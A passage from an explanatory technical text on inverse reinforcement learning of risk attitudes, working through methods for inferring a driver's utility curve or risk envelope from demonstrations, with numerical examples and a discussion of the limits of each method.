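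Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version of the point about certainty for expected utility. If every action has a predictable result, the best policies under any increasing utility function are also the best for a risk-neutral person, because an increasing curve never changes the order of the totals. Demonstrations without randomness are therefore ideal for learning stakes, since risk attitude can't affect the choices in them. They can also show the size of the stakes, because penalties add up over a trip. A driver who would take a 20-minute detour to avoid a certain scratch, but not a 30-minute one, considers a scratch about as bad as 20 to 30 minutes of extra driving.

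Ordinary driving includes moments when the uncertainty has been resolved, and these can be used to estimate a driver's costs separately from their risk attitude. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a car-following task that divides each stretch of driving into two phases. In the "prepare" phase, the driver doesn't yet know whether the car ahead will speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and in the "react" phase, the driver has seen what it is doing. The learner estimates the cost function from the react phase alone, then uses it to infer risk attitude from the prepare phase. Errors in the estimated costs therefore carry over to the estimated risk attitude, and Chen and colleagues warn that their multi-step method depends heavily on how well it recovers the costs.

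When a researcher can't state the odds, it may be possible to measure what the driver believes. Suppose the driver must choose between losing $10 if the car ahead brakes in the next minute and losing $10 if a red ball comes out of an urn with a known mix. The researcher varies the mix until the driver has no preference. The two bets have the same stakes, and a driver with a definite probability in mind will apply the same risk attitude to both, so the share of red balls at that point equals the believed chance of braking. (CVaR treats all chances above α alike, so for a CVaR driver this works only below α.)

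Ambiguity aversion would distort the measurement, because the driver would accept worse odds from the urn just to know what they are. Asking for matching probabilities for both braking and not braking exposes the problem, because the two should add up to 100%. In the earlier Ellsberg urn example, a person who thought the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70% red would give a matching probability of 70% for a loss on either colour, for a total of 140%.

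### What a single environment leaves open

A learner that knows both the stakes and the odds could still be far from knowing the demonstrator's risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli study a demonstrator who follows expected utility, where the utility u can be any continuous, increasing function of the total cost. The learner has to infer u from the costs, the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's full policy. In general, it can only narrow u down to a set of functions that all make the observed policy optimal.

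They give several small examples in which the remaining curves differ on something important. The versions here use costs between 0 and 100, converted from the original rewards and rounded, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 100.

In one example, a demonstrator chooses equal chances of losing 0, 25, 75 or 100 over equal chances of losing 25 or 75. If u(x) is how bad it is to lose x, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 100, the choice implies only that u(25) + u(75) is at least 100. This is true of a curve with u(25) = 99 and u(75) = 99.5, where losing 25 is nearly as bad as losing 100, and also of one with u(25) = 50 and u(75) = 99.5. If the rejected option is replaced with a 70% chance of losing 100, the new option has an expected badness of 70 under both curves. The four-outcome option has an expected badness of about 75 under the first curve and 62 under the second, so the demonstrator would switch to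 the new option under the first curve but not under the second.

A change in the costs can have the same effect, even when the curves are close. Lazzati and Metelli describe two curves that differ only at a cost of 33, where one has a value of 40 and the other 47. Both fit the demonstrator's original choice, but they imply different best actions after the costs of the outcomes change.

Inferring the wrong utility curve can mislead a learner even in the environment where the demonstrations were made. Suppose a demonstrator accepts a sure loss of 50 when the alternative is a 91% chance of losing 100. Under one compatible curve, u(50) is 91, so the demonstrator was indifferent and a learner could choose the gamble instead. Under another, u(50) is about 0.1, so the demonstrator hardly minds losing 50, and the gamble is about 900 times as bad as the sure loss. If the second curve is correct but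 the learner picks the first, it could take the gamble and still be imitating perfectly according to its own curve. Copying the demonstrator's actions directly would avoid this mistake, as Lazzati and Metelli note, but would give no guidance in a new environment.

Their last example includes an option that involves no loss. The demonstrator takes it, as anyone would, so the choice doesn't show whether they rate a loss of 50 at 45 or 95. A learner would therefore have no basis for judging someone else's policy on this demonstrator's behalf. Much competent behaviour may be similarly uninformative. For example, a driver who uses an empty lane reveals little about their attitude to risk.

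Demonstrations in several environments narrow the set of possible curves, because a curve must fit all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in the limit only one curve remains. Their proof uses the standard gamble, a method from decision theory. To find u(50), the researcher offers a choice between a sure loss of 50 and a chance q of losing 100, and varies q until the person is indifferent. At that point u(50) = 100q.

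For the driver with the power curve k = 1.2, the point of indifference is q = 43.5%, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral driver. A researcher could approach it by repeated halving:

- At q = 50%, the driver takes the sure loss.
- At q = 25%, the driver takes the gamble.
- At q = 37.5%, the driver takes the gamble again.
- At q = 43.75%, the driver takes the sure loss, so the answer lies between 37.5% and 43.75%.

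Three more choices would narrow the range to less than one percentage point. If the driver never makes a mistake, measuring one point on the curve this precisely would take seven choices, and measuring twenty points would take 140.

The theorem, however, assumes that the learner sees the demonstrator in every possible environment, with every combination of costs and transition probabilities. In each one, the learner must see all the optimal policies so that it can tell when the demonstrator is indifferent, whereas a real person picks just one option. The demonstrator must also optimise perfectly and keep the same utility curve throughout. Lazzati and Metelli call multiple environments a "possible" solution, and the theorem does not show how much a handful of them would help.

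Researchers can get some useful variation without building new environments, because a person may reach the same situation after different gains or losses. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in each situation of a five-step task with money rewards, given different amounts earned so far. The participants had complete information about the task, and 10 of the 15 gave answers that depended on the amount already earned. A learner that recorded only the current situation would treat those differences as noise, even though they are evidence about the shape of u.

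### Choosing hazards as the demonstrator drives

In a simulator, or when a robot works beside a person, the learner can influence which hazards the person faces. Chen and colleagues use this to avoid collecting redundant demonstrations. They assume the demonstrator has a coherent risk measure, so the learner must find the demonstrator's risk envelope.

With three possible disturbances, such as a lead car that speeds up, slows down or holds its speed, every probability distribution over them is a point in a triangle. The learner starts with the whole triangle as its estimate of the envelope. Each demonstration rules out some distributions, because the observed action would not have been optimal if the demonstrator's envelope had included them. The demonstration cuts the triangle along a straight line and removes everything on one side. If an earlier cut has already removed that region, the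 demonstration adds nothing. In one run with randomly drawn disturbances, the 10th and 29th demonstrations shrank the estimate, but the 31st and 47th did not.

The angle of a cut depends only on what the chosen action would cost under each disturbance, so the learner can predict roughly which cuts might come next. The method has four steps:

1. For each disturbance j, work out the situation that it would put the demonstrator in.
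2. Sample many possible actions in that situation. The learner doesn't yet know the demonstrator's policy, so it treats all actions as equally likely.
3. Compute the angle of the cut that each action would produce, and compare it with the angles of earlier cuts that shrank the estimate. The more they differ on average, the higher the disturbance's score U_j.
4. Choose disturbance j with a probability proportional to exp(U_j).

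In an illustrated case, the three disturbances had probabilities of 51%, 31% and 17%, and the learner drew the first. By the eighth demonstration, it had removed a region that was still intact at the 47th demonstration in the run with random disturbances.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on six randomly generated systems with simulated demonstrators whose envelopes were known. They ran the original and active methods 30 times on each system, with 100 steps per run, and measured how well the estimated envelope predicted 200 new actions. The active method converged faster and varied less from run to run. The original method also converged quickly in many runs, but an unlucky series of disturbances could delay it, and much of the active method's advantage comes from avoiding such series.

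These simulations assume that the demonstrators never make mistakes, the learner knows the costs, and the envelope never changes. Chen and colleagues also studied people in a driving simulator, but there the lead car's manoeuvres were random, with fixed probabilities. Participants tended to change their driving style between sessions, which made it hard to compare a session with active selection to one without. The researchers therefore examined one continuous session and checked afterwards whether the method would have favoured the disturbances that turned out to be informative.

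Active selection may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If the learner chose the lead car's manoeuvres, the odds would shift during the session. A driver who noticed the lead car braking more often would reasonably keep a larger gap, and the learner would attribute that gap to a fixed envelope. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt in this way. Telling participants the odds at each stage would reduce the problem but would also remove the ambiguity that the envelope is partly meant to capture.

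### Designing questions for a list of candidates

In Cheng and colleagues' method, the learner sets the probability of every outcome under every action, asks the demonstrator to choose, and uses the answer to design the next question. The application they have in mind is automated financial advice, which usually begins with a questionnaire about the client's attitude to risk.

The learner in Cheng and colleagues' setup starts with a finite list of candidates, one of which is correct. Each candidate combines a cost function with a spectral risk measure, so the learner has to infer the stakes and the risk attitude together. The demonstrator is assumed to know the probabilities and always answer optimally, which rules out mistaken beliefs. Under these conditions, Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two different candidates, there is a question whose optimal answer differs between them.

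The proof requires at least three different cost levels. If the only outcomes are a crash and no crash, everyone prefers the option with the lower chance of a crash, whatever the cost of the crash and however risk-averse they are. The proof also excludes people who consider only the worst case, because it requires the weight on the worst outcomes to be bounded.

If all the options are risky, a question must include a probability above 0.4 to separate a risk-neutral driver from a CVaR driver with α = 0.4. For example, the driver could choose between a 60% chance of a minor collision that costs 50 and a 25% chance of a crash that costs 100. The risk-neutral driver accepts the risk of a crash because its expected cost is 25, compared with 30 for the collision. The CVaR driver accepts the risk of a minor collision because its CVaR is 50, compared with 62.5 for the crash. If both probabilities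 were ten times smaller, both drivers would accept the risk of a crash.

To keep score, the learner computes the regret of each answer under each candidate, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one if that candidate is correct. Its confidence in candidate ℓ after N questions is

Q_N(ℓ) ∝ exp(−k × total regret of the N answers under ℓ)

The constant k sets how strongly the learner updates on each answer. Suppose the driver chooses the minor collision. This choice has a regret of 0 for the CVaR candidate and 5 for the risk-neutral candidate, or 0.05 when costs run from 0 to 1. With k = 4, the value that Cheng and colleagues use in their main simulations, the weight of the risk-neutral candidate falls by a factor of exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. If the two candidates started out equally likely, the risk-neutral candidate now has a probability of 45% and the CVaR candidate 55%.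 The probabilities change this little even when the driver is a perfect demonstrator, whose choice should rule out the risk-neutral candidate.

This caution may protect against mistaken answers, though Cheng and colleagues did not test that. It also makes good questions valuable. One of their rules takes the two leading candidates, calculates the regret of each one's preferred answer under the other, and picks the question with the largest product of the two regrets. The product is 5 × 12.5 = 62.5 for the question about collisions and 0 for the version with probabilities ten times smaller. Another rule averages this product over pairs of candidates, weighted by the learner's confidence in them.

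Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on simulated demonstrators. The 36 candidates combined three cost functions with 12 risk attitudes, each a mix of the plain average and one CVaR at a level between 0.5 and 0.8. With questions chosen at random, the learner took up to 5,000 rounds to settle on the correct candidate. Both rules were much faster over 25 runs. A larger k speeds up learning further, but too large a k can make the learner settle on the wrong candidate.

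In another simulation, the correct risk attitude lay between two of the 21 candidates. The learner eventually converged on the closest candidate when the questions were designed, but never converged when they were random. Converging on the closest candidate is useful when the candidates are closely spaced, as they were here. If they were sparse, the learner could become just as confident in a poor approximation.

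The candidates in these simulations were also only mildly risk-averse. CVaR at α = 0.5 averages over the worst half of outcomes, which is far from focusing on a disaster that happens once in a thousand trips. The simulations show that question design saves time in telling moderate attitudes apart, but they don't test whether it can distinguish people who differ only in how they treat rare disasters.

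Cheng and colleagues show that, if the costs are already known, a single question can in theory be enough to identify someone's risk attitude. The question has as many options as there are candidate risk attitudes, and each attitude leads to a different choice. For the 12 risk attitudes in their simulation, the question would offer 12 gambles over 25 possible losses, which a computer could answer reliably but a person probably could not.

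### Lists of lotteries

When the outcomes are sums of money, designing an environment means asking which of several random losses a person would rather face. Economists have long measured risk attitudes this way. In a well-known 2002 version, Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people ten pairs of lotteries, each with a safer and a riskier option. The odds changed by ten percentage points from one pair to the next, and the pair at which a person switched between the options indicated how risk-averse they were.

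Here is a similar list for losses. The safer lottery costs 50 with probability q and 40 otherwise. The riskier one costs 100 with probability q and 0 otherwise. At q = 10% most people would probably accept the riskier lottery, and as q rises they switch to the safer one:

| Person | Accepts the riskier lottery up to | Chooses the safer lottery from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | q = 40% | q = 50% |
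| Power curve, k = 1.2 | q = 30% | q = 40% |
| Power curve, k = 2 | q = 10% | q = 20% |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | q = 10% | q = 20% |

The list avoids the confusion over rare hazards by stating the odds and paying in money. Each row still gives only a range, so a CVaR user who switches between 10% and 20% could have any α between about 0.23 and 0.45.

The last two people in the table switch at the same row, so this list can't show which model is correct. Adding a certain loss of 100 to every outcome would separate the models. The CVaR user would still switch at 20%, because the added loss shifts both options equally. The person with k = 2 becomes less cautious after a certain loss, so they would accept the riskier lottery up to 30% and switch at 40%. Multiplying all the losses by ten wouldn't separate the models, because neither person's choices depend on the scale. A researcher who wants to choose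 between models therefore needs lists for which the models predict different switch points, not just more rows.

Lotteries measure how people treat risks to their money, which is a drawback for a learner that is meant to drive a car. If people have the same attitude to risk on the road, the learner can combine lottery choices with driving choices to infer what a driver believes about the odds of a crash. Suppose lotteries give α = 0.4, choices without uncertainty give a crash cost of 100, and the driver will accept a cost of at most 5 to avoid following closely. Setting 100p/0.4 equal to 5 gives p = 2%, so the driver believes a crash is twice as likely as it really is. But if the driver is more risk-averse about injuries than about money, with α = 0.2 on the road, the same choice implies p = 1%, which is accurate. To find out which is right, the researcher has to measure the driver's beliefs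 separately or state the odds during the driving task.

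## Estimating a coherent risk measure

Majumdar and colleagues introduced a method in which each demonstration prunes the learner's estimate of the risk envelope, and Chen and colleagues later made it faster. Singh and colleagues worked out when this estimate correctly predicts the demonstrator's actions. They also extended the approach to longer plans, which required replacing the pruning with a statistical fit.

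### What one gap reveals

Suppose a driver chooses the size of the gap, u, behind a leader that will either keep its speed or brake. The driver's cost is u² if the leader keeps its speed and (u − 4)² + 12 if it brakes. The ideal gap would therefore be 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, and braking adds 12 whatever the gap. If the leader brakes with probability q, the expected cost is

(1 − q)u² + q[(u − 4)² + 12] = u² + q(28 − 8u)

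The slope of this curve is 2u − 8q, which is zero at u = 4q. A risk-neutral driver who believes q is 0.3 picks a gap of 1.2.

The learner knows the costs and sees the driver pick u = 2. This gap satisfies the condition for a minimum at q = 0.5, where the expected cost is 10. A coherent driver judges each gap by its highest expected cost over the envelope, so no probability in the envelope can give u = 2 an expected cost above 10. The cost at this gap is 4 if the leader keeps its speed and 16 if it brakes, so the expected cost is 4 + 12q, where q is the probability of braking. Keeping this at or below 10 requires every q in the envelope to be at most 0.5.

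The same calculation for other gaps gives quite different amounts of information:

| Observed gap | Braking probability that satisfies the condition | Expected cost there | What the learner concludes about the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 6.96 | Braking is at most 30% likely |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 | Braking is at most 50% likely |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12 | Braking is at most 75% likely |
| 3.5 | 0.875 | 12.25 | Nothing |
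| 3.8 | 0.95 | 12.16 | Braking is at least 95% likely |
| 5 | None (it would have to be 1.25) | – | No envelope fits |

At a gap of 3.5 both outcomes cost 12.25, so the probabilities make no difference. A driver with the widest possible envelope would also pick this gap, because any other gap makes one of the two outcomes worse. Beyond 3.5, the outcome where the leader keeps its speed costs more, so the learner obtains a lower limit on the probability of braking instead of an upper one. A gap above 4 is too large for either outcome, so the learner has to conclude that its costs or its list of outcomes are wrong.

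### Half-spaces and linear programs

With more than two outcomes, a distribution v is a list of probabilities, one per outcome, and the set of all such lists is the simplex. Let g(u) be the list of costs that action u would have under each outcome, so that its expected cost is g(u)·v, the sum of each cost times its probability. The demonstrator with envelope P solves

min over u of max over v in P of g(u)·v

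The learner knows g but not P. Majumdar and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which generalise the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum to problems with limits on the action. The method runs as follows:

1. Take the whole simplex as the first estimate of the envelope.
2. For an observed action u*, consider every distribution v for which u* satisfies the conditions for minimising g(u)·v.
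3. Find the highest expected cost, g(u*)·v, among those distributions. Call it τ′.
4. Discard every distribution for which g(u*)·v is greater than τ′.
5. Repeat with the next action, keeping all the earlier cuts.

Steps 2 and 3 form a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns. Computers solve such problems quickly. Step 4 keeps a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The costs g(u*) determine the boundary's orientation, and τ′ determines its position.

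This cut never discards part of the true envelope. At the demonstrator's chosen action, some distribution in the envelope both attains the highest expected cost, τ*, and makes the action satisfy the conditions. (If several distributions tie for the highest cost, some mixture of them does so.) The linear program maximizes over a set that includes this distribution, so its maximum τ′ is at least τ*. Every distribution in the envelope has an expected cost of at most τ*, so the cut removes none of them.

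With two outcomes, the gap of 2 left only one candidate for q, but with three, several distributions can explain the same action, so the cut is looser. Suppose the leader might also swerve, at a cost of (u − 2)² + 12. A driver who chooses a gap of 2 could then be worried about a 50% chance of braking, with an expected cost of 10, or about a certain swerve, with a cost of 12. The linear program returns 12. Among distributions with no chance of a swerve, the cut now allows braking probabilities up to two-thirds instead of one-half. The learner can't safely tighten the cut on this evidence, because a driver whose envelope contained both a certain swerve and a two-thirds chance of braking would also choose a gap of 2.

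Earlier demonstrations can tighten the cut. In step 2, the learner can search only the distributions they have not ruled out, instead of the whole simplex. If these distributions all give a swerve at most a 20% chance, the linear program returns 10.4, and the limit on the probability of braking (again with no chance of a swerve) falls to about 53%.

Actions at a physical limit can be very informative or not informative at all. Suppose the driver in the two-outcome example can only choose gaps between 1 and 3. A driver at the minimum gap of 1 might have wanted a smaller one, but the learner can still conclude that braking is at most 25% likely throughout the envelope. A driver at the maximum gap of 3 might have wanted a larger one, so any probability of braking from 75% to 100% could explain the choice, and the learner can't discard anything.

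### When the predictions converge

Singh and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations the estimate predicts the demonstrator's action exactly. Their theorem covers single decisions with known costs and requires three things:

- Under each outcome, the cost is strictly convex in the action (a curve with a single lowest point and no flat stretches), varies continuously with the state, and stays below any given level only for a bounded range of actions.
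- The demonstrator always acts optimally and keeps the same envelope.
- The demonstrations are dense in a convex, bounded region of states that includes its boundary. However small a neighbourhood in that region one picks, some demonstration falls inside it.

The proof uses the tightened program. After each cut, the estimate still contains a distribution that gives the observed action its highest expected cost and under which that action has the lowest expected cost of any action. No other action can then have a lower worst-case expected cost, so the estimate reproduces the action just observed. Because demonstrations come arbitrarily close to every state in the region, the match extends by continuity to all of those states.

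The theorem guarantees that the estimated envelope will reproduce the driver's actions, but other envelopes may reproduce them too. A driver who picks u = 2 could have an envelope that runs from 0% to 50%, one that runs from 30% to 50%, or one that contains only 50%. If braking is the worse outcome in every state the driver visits, all three predict the same gap, so no amount of data will distinguish them.

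The two drivers and the pruned estimate give different gaps in a situation where the extra cost of 12 arises when the leader keeps its speed. The worst case is now the lowest probability of braking in the range. The driver with the 30–50% envelope picks a gap of 1.2, and the one who considers only 50% picks 2. The pruned estimate, which still runs from 0% to 50%, predicts a gap of 0.5. A single demonstration in this situation would correct the estimate. After seeing a gap of 1.2, the learner would conclude that the driver considers braking at least 30% likely, and so would recover the 30–50% envelope from two observations. In practice, the density condition means that the estimate is reliable in the kinds of situation the demonstrations cover. Elsewhere, distributions may survive because no demonstration has tested them.

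Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the identifiability of coherent risk measures in IRL remained largely unresolved beyond this single-period case with known, strictly convex costs. Driving costs can be non-convex. A driver can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two manoeuvres hits it, so the cost has two low points with a peak between them. Even then, the pruning never discards part of the true envelope, because the best action must still satisfy the KKT conditions. Whether the predictions converge in such cases is an open problem.

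Singh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated linear system with quadratic costs, which satisfies the convexity condition. The system had 10 state variables, 5 control inputs and 3 possible disturbances, with randomly generated dynamics and a randomly generated true envelope. After about 20 sampled states, the estimated envelope nearly matched the true one. Prediction error on a separate set of 30 demonstrations fell sharply sooner, after about 10 training demonstrations. However, the simulated demonstrator solved its problem exactly each time, so the test shows how quickly the estimate improves when every cut is correct. Even then, the order of the cuts matters, as the redundant cuts in Chen and colleagues' later simulations showed.

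### One mistake is permanent

People do not solve the problem exactly, and the pruning method cannot undo a cut. Suppose the driver with a 50% upper limit picks a gap of 2 nine times and then, while distracted, lets the gap shrink to 1. The learner infers that braking is at most 25% likely and predicts a gap of 1 from then on, even if the driver returns to a gap of 2 for the rest of the day. A lapse to a gap of 3 would not change the estimate, because it rules out only probabilities above 75%, which the learner has already discarded, so the smallest gap on record determines the estimate in this example.

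Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the opposite case. If a demonstrator switches from a risk-averse to a risk-neutral policy midway, their method will still classify the person as risk-averse, because it cannot restore the parts of the simplex it removed earlier. The type of error depends on what the early cuts removed. If the driver changes enough, the cuts can contradict one another and leave no distribution. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier methods, including this one, for assuming that people's choices are always consistent with their risk preferences.

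### When the costs are unknown too

So far, the driver's cost for each outcome has been given. If it isn't, the learner must also estimate the cost weights c (non-negative and summing to one) on features such as lost time and closeness to the leader. The optimality conditions then multiply the unknown probability v(j) of outcome j by the unknown weight c(h) of feature h, so the program is no longer linear.

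Majumdar and colleagues restore linearity by treating each product as one unknown:

z(j, h) = v(j) × c(h)

The entries of z lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The learner solves a linear program in z and accumulates half-spaces as before, but now prunes a set of matrices instead of a set of probability distributions. It can predict actions directly from this set by finding the action with the lowest worst-case cost over the remaining matrices.

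Summing z over the outcomes gives the weights, because the probabilities sum to one, and summing it over the features gives the probabilities, because the weights sum to one. Singh and colleagues do this at every vertex (corner) of the surviving set. Each vertex yields one estimate of the weights and one probability distribution, and these distributions span the estimated envelope. Separating the weights from the probabilities matters for predicting a driver's behavior in a new setting where the costs differ but the risk attitude is the same. It also reduces the computation needed for prediction, since the set of matrices can have very many vertices.

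The sums always produce an answer, including for matrices that don't correspond to any driver. Here are two matrices with the same row and column totals:

| Outcome | Consistent: lost time | Consistent: closeness | Inconsistent: lost time | Inconsistent: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its speed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leader brakes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both matrices give weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a 50% chance of braking, but only the consistent one is the product of those weights and probabilities. The inconsistent one describes someone who cares about closeness only when the leader brakes, which the model rules out. Such a product has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank-one condition is not convex, so the linear program doesn't enforce it, and the surviving set usually contains matrices that no driver could have produced.

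If the vertices all have rank one and the learner has recovered the set of matrices exactly, the weight estimates coincide and the envelope is correct. Neither condition is guaranteed. Singh and colleagues tried the procedure on their linear system with three random quadratic features and 200 demonstrations. The estimated envelope was close to the true one, and the weight estimates clustered tightly around the true weights.

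That test was easier because the random features contributed to the cost under every disturbance. A collision contributes only if the leader brakes, so the problem of rare hazards returns: the product method can't separate a high cost of collision from a high judged probability of braking. Separating them requires a feature that affects the cost under several outcomes, or a moment when the outcome is certain.

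### Prepare and react

The multi-step version takes such moments from the react phases described earlier, after the driver has seen the leader's new manoeuvre. In Majumdar and colleagues' driving game, the leader picked a new manoeuvre at random every two seconds, and an on-screen timer counted down to the next one. They modelled the driver as preparing during the last 0.3 seconds before the new manoeuvre and reacting for 1.7 seconds afterwards. A driver who prepares well puts the car where it can recover well whatever the leader does.

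The driver's plan consists of one series of actions for the prepare phase and a separate reaction to each possible manoeuvre. The learner sees only the reaction to the manoeuvre that actually happened, but needs all of them to work out what the preparation was worth. Majumdar and colleagues fill in the rest in three steps:

1. Estimate the cost weights from the react phases alone.
2. For each manoeuvre that didn't happen, compute the reaction that would have been cheapest under those weights.
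3. Combine the observed preparation with the full set of reactions, solve a linear program like the one for single decisions, and cut the simplex.

The linear program took about 0.1 seconds for each two-second stretch on an ordinary laptop.

This works because the model looks ahead to only one random event. Singh and colleagues wanted to model a driver who plans for two or more, using a nested risk measure with the same envelope at each stage. The driver's reaction to the first manoeuvre then also prepares for the second, so it depends on the envelope that the learner is trying to find. The learner would have to solve for the unobserved reactions and the envelope together, instead of filling in the reactions first and pruning the envelope afterwards. That problem is non-convex and, in their assessment, intractable.

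### Fitting the envelope by maximum likelihood

Their solution is to fix the directions of the half-spaces in advance and learn only their positions. The envelope has the form

P_r = { v in the simplex : a_j·v ≤ b_j − r_j, for j = 1, …, M }

Each a_j is a fixed direction, b_j is the largest value that a_j·v takes in the simplex, and the offset r_j is how far the learner moves the boundary inward. With all offsets at zero, the envelope is the whole simplex. Singh and colleagues call this method semi-parametric. The learner fits a fixed number of parameters, but with enough directions those parameters can describe any envelope with flat sides.

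Singh and colleagues used eight directions for their driving game, which has four manoeuvres. The directions set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. For example, an upper offset of 0.5 and a lower offset of 0.3 for braking would keep its probability between 30% and 50%. These limits can't express a relation between manoeuvres, such as a driver always treating braking as at least twice as likely as acceleration. That would require another direction, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the earlier pruning method could supply candidates.

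The model also limits the driver's choices. K-means, an algorithm that groups similar data and represents each group by its average, reduces each participant's recorded inputs to 15 typical sequences of pedal and steering movements for the first stage and 5 for the second. Each sequence lasts 1.5 seconds and covers both the prepare and the react phase. The driver picks a whole sequence in advance and doesn't adjust it when the leader's new manoeuvre begins. The model therefore loses part of the original idea, a separate reaction to each manoeuvre within a stage.

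The learner then values each sequence by working backwards, as in the nested measures described earlier. For the last stage, the value of a sequence u is its risk-adjusted cost:

T(u) = ρ_r(C(u))

C(u) is the uncertain cost of the sequence, and ρ_r is the coherent risk measure with envelope P_r. For an earlier stage, the learner adds the value of what comes next:

T(u) = ρ_r( C(u) + softmin over u′ of T_next(u′) )

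The softmin, −ln Σ exp(−T_next(u′)), is a smooth substitute for the minimum that lets the learner calculate how T responds to small changes in the parameters. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues instead used a weighted average that favours the low-cost sequences, because it was numerically more stable. The recursion for T is a soft, risk-sensitive version of the Bellman recursion, the standard way to solve a sequence of decisions from the end backwards. With 15 first-stage sequences, 4 manoeuvres and 5 second-stage sequences, each decision requires solving 315 small linear programs.

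The Boltzmann choice model gives each first-stage sequence a probability proportional to exp(−T(u)/σ), where σ sets the amount of noise. The learner then uses maximum likelihood, searching for the offsets and cost weights that make the observed sequences most probable.

The noise term changes how the learner treats mistakes. Suppose the earlier driver, who picks a gap of 2 nine times and a gap of 1 once, can choose only gaps of 1, 2 and 3. These have values 1 + 20Q, 4 + 12Q and 9 + 4Q, where Q is the highest probability of braking in the envelope. With σ = 1, the observed choices are most probable when Q is about 0.47. The single lapse lowers the estimate slightly from 0.5, whereas pruning would have lowered it permanently to 0.25. The lowest probability in the envelope does not appear in any of the three values, so it does not affect the likelihood, and maximum likelihood will report a lower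 limit that the data do not determine.

### What the statistical fit gives up

With pruning and known costs, the estimate always contains the true envelope, so it may overstate the demonstrator's assessment of a risk but never understates it. An outcome that no demonstration has tested can therefore keep a probability of up to 100%. A maximum likelihood estimate may be too small in some directions and too large in others, so a car that used it could treat a prospect as safer than the driver does. The convergence theorem also doesn't apply to this estimate, so more data won't necessarily lead to the right predictions.

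The search moves uphill from its starting point and can end at a local peak, because the likelihood is not a concave function of the offsets and weights. The likelihood also has kinks wherever one of the nested linear programs has more than one solution, and the formula for the uphill direction fails there. Singh and colleagues avoid the kinks with two improvised fixes, moving redundant boundaries inward in steps of 0.01 and slightly distorting the costs when these line up with a boundary. They describe this kind of optimisation as an active area of research, and justify accepting these weaknesses with experimental results rather than a proof. Unlike pruning, their method handles plans over several random events and tolerates imperfect driving.

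### Signs that an estimate has failed

Both versions return an envelope whether or not it is any good, but several symptoms can warn the analyst:

- **Scattered weight estimates.** With the product method, each vertex gives its own estimate of the cost weights. Singh and colleagues treat tight clustering as a good indication of an accurate recovery. The estimates would scatter if a collision could happen only when the leader brakes, because the weight of a collision when the leader keeps its speed never affects an action, and so no demonstration can limit it.
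- **Vertices far from rank one.** These matrices don't separate into one set of weights and one distribution, so the row and column totals are not estimates of anything the driver has. The set may still predict actions, but the analyst shouldn't interpret its parts.
- **An envelope that fills most of the simplex.** This happened with one of the ten drivers in Majumdar and colleagues' experiment, and they suggest that the method needed more data for that person. An envelope this wide resembles extreme caution, but it may only mean that few cuts removed anything.
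- **Actions that no envelope explains.** A gap of 5 in the worked example is one. In a milder case, Majumdar and colleagues found that a cautious driver fell back even further than their fitted model predicted. They suspect that the driver overestimated how much the leader could slow down, and propose adding a slower manoeuvre to the list of outcomes even though it never occurs.
- **Overfitted offsets.** Singh and colleagues fitted eight offsets and six cost weights to about a minute of driving per person. For one risk-averse driver, the fitted envelope put the probability of the leader slowing down at roughly 50% to 85%, when the true figure was 30%. The model then predicted braking about 1.5 seconds too early at some points where the cars were far apart. They attribute such errors to slight overfitting and expect that more training data would narrow the range.

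Overfitting is the hardest of these problems to recognise from the envelope alone, because real ambiguity aversion also produces a wide range of probabilities for braking. To check for it, the analyst can refit the model on separate stretches of the same person's driving. If the limits of that range move a lot while the driving style stays the same, they depend more on the sample than on the driver.

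## Estimating a utility function or a probability-weighting curve

Singh and colleagues needed eight offsets to describe one driver's envelope, and a minute of driving was probably too little data to fit them. A curve can describe a risk attitude with fewer parameters, sometimes only one. It also works when there are too many possible outcomes to list. But a learner that uses a curve can't represent ambiguity aversion.

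### A curve applied to surprises

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in a journal in 2020, model the demonstrator as someone who has learned from experience. Their starting point is Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total cost of each action in each state and corrects it after every try. The correction depends on the prediction error:

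y = c + d × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here c is the cost just paid, d is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. A positive y means that things went worse than predicted. Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction of y to the estimate. Ratliff and Mazumdar first pass y through a curve v with the shape that prospect theory uses:

- for a bad surprise, v(y) = k₋ × y^ζ₋
- for a good surprise, v(y) = −k₊ × |y|^ζ₊

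The estimate settles where good and bad surprises balance, so that E[v(y)] = 0. Suppose both exponents are 1, and the driver from the earlier example values following closely at 2. A trip without a crash is then a good surprise of 2, and a crash is a bad surprise of 98. These balance if the extra weight on bad surprises is (0.99 × 2) / (0.01 × 98), or about 2.02. A driver with a larger weight keeps the gap.

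The exponents also affect whether the driver keeps the gap. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates (exponents of 0.88 and an extra weight of 2.25), following closely has a value of only 1.34 and the driver doesn't keep the gap. An exponent below 1 shrinks one large surprise more than many small ones, so the extra weight would have to be about 3.2 for the driver to keep it. Only the ratio of k₋ to k₊ affects behaviour, because doubling both doesn't move the balance point.

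This model also assumes that the reference point is the driver's own prediction, so a delay that the driver expected doesn't count as a loss. Fitting the model doesn't test this assumption.

To infer the curve, the learner assumes Boltzmann choice over the Q values and looks for the parameters that make the observed actions most probable:

1. Guess the parameters of the curve.
2. Update Q repeatedly until it settles.
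3. Work out how each Q value would respond to a small change in each parameter.
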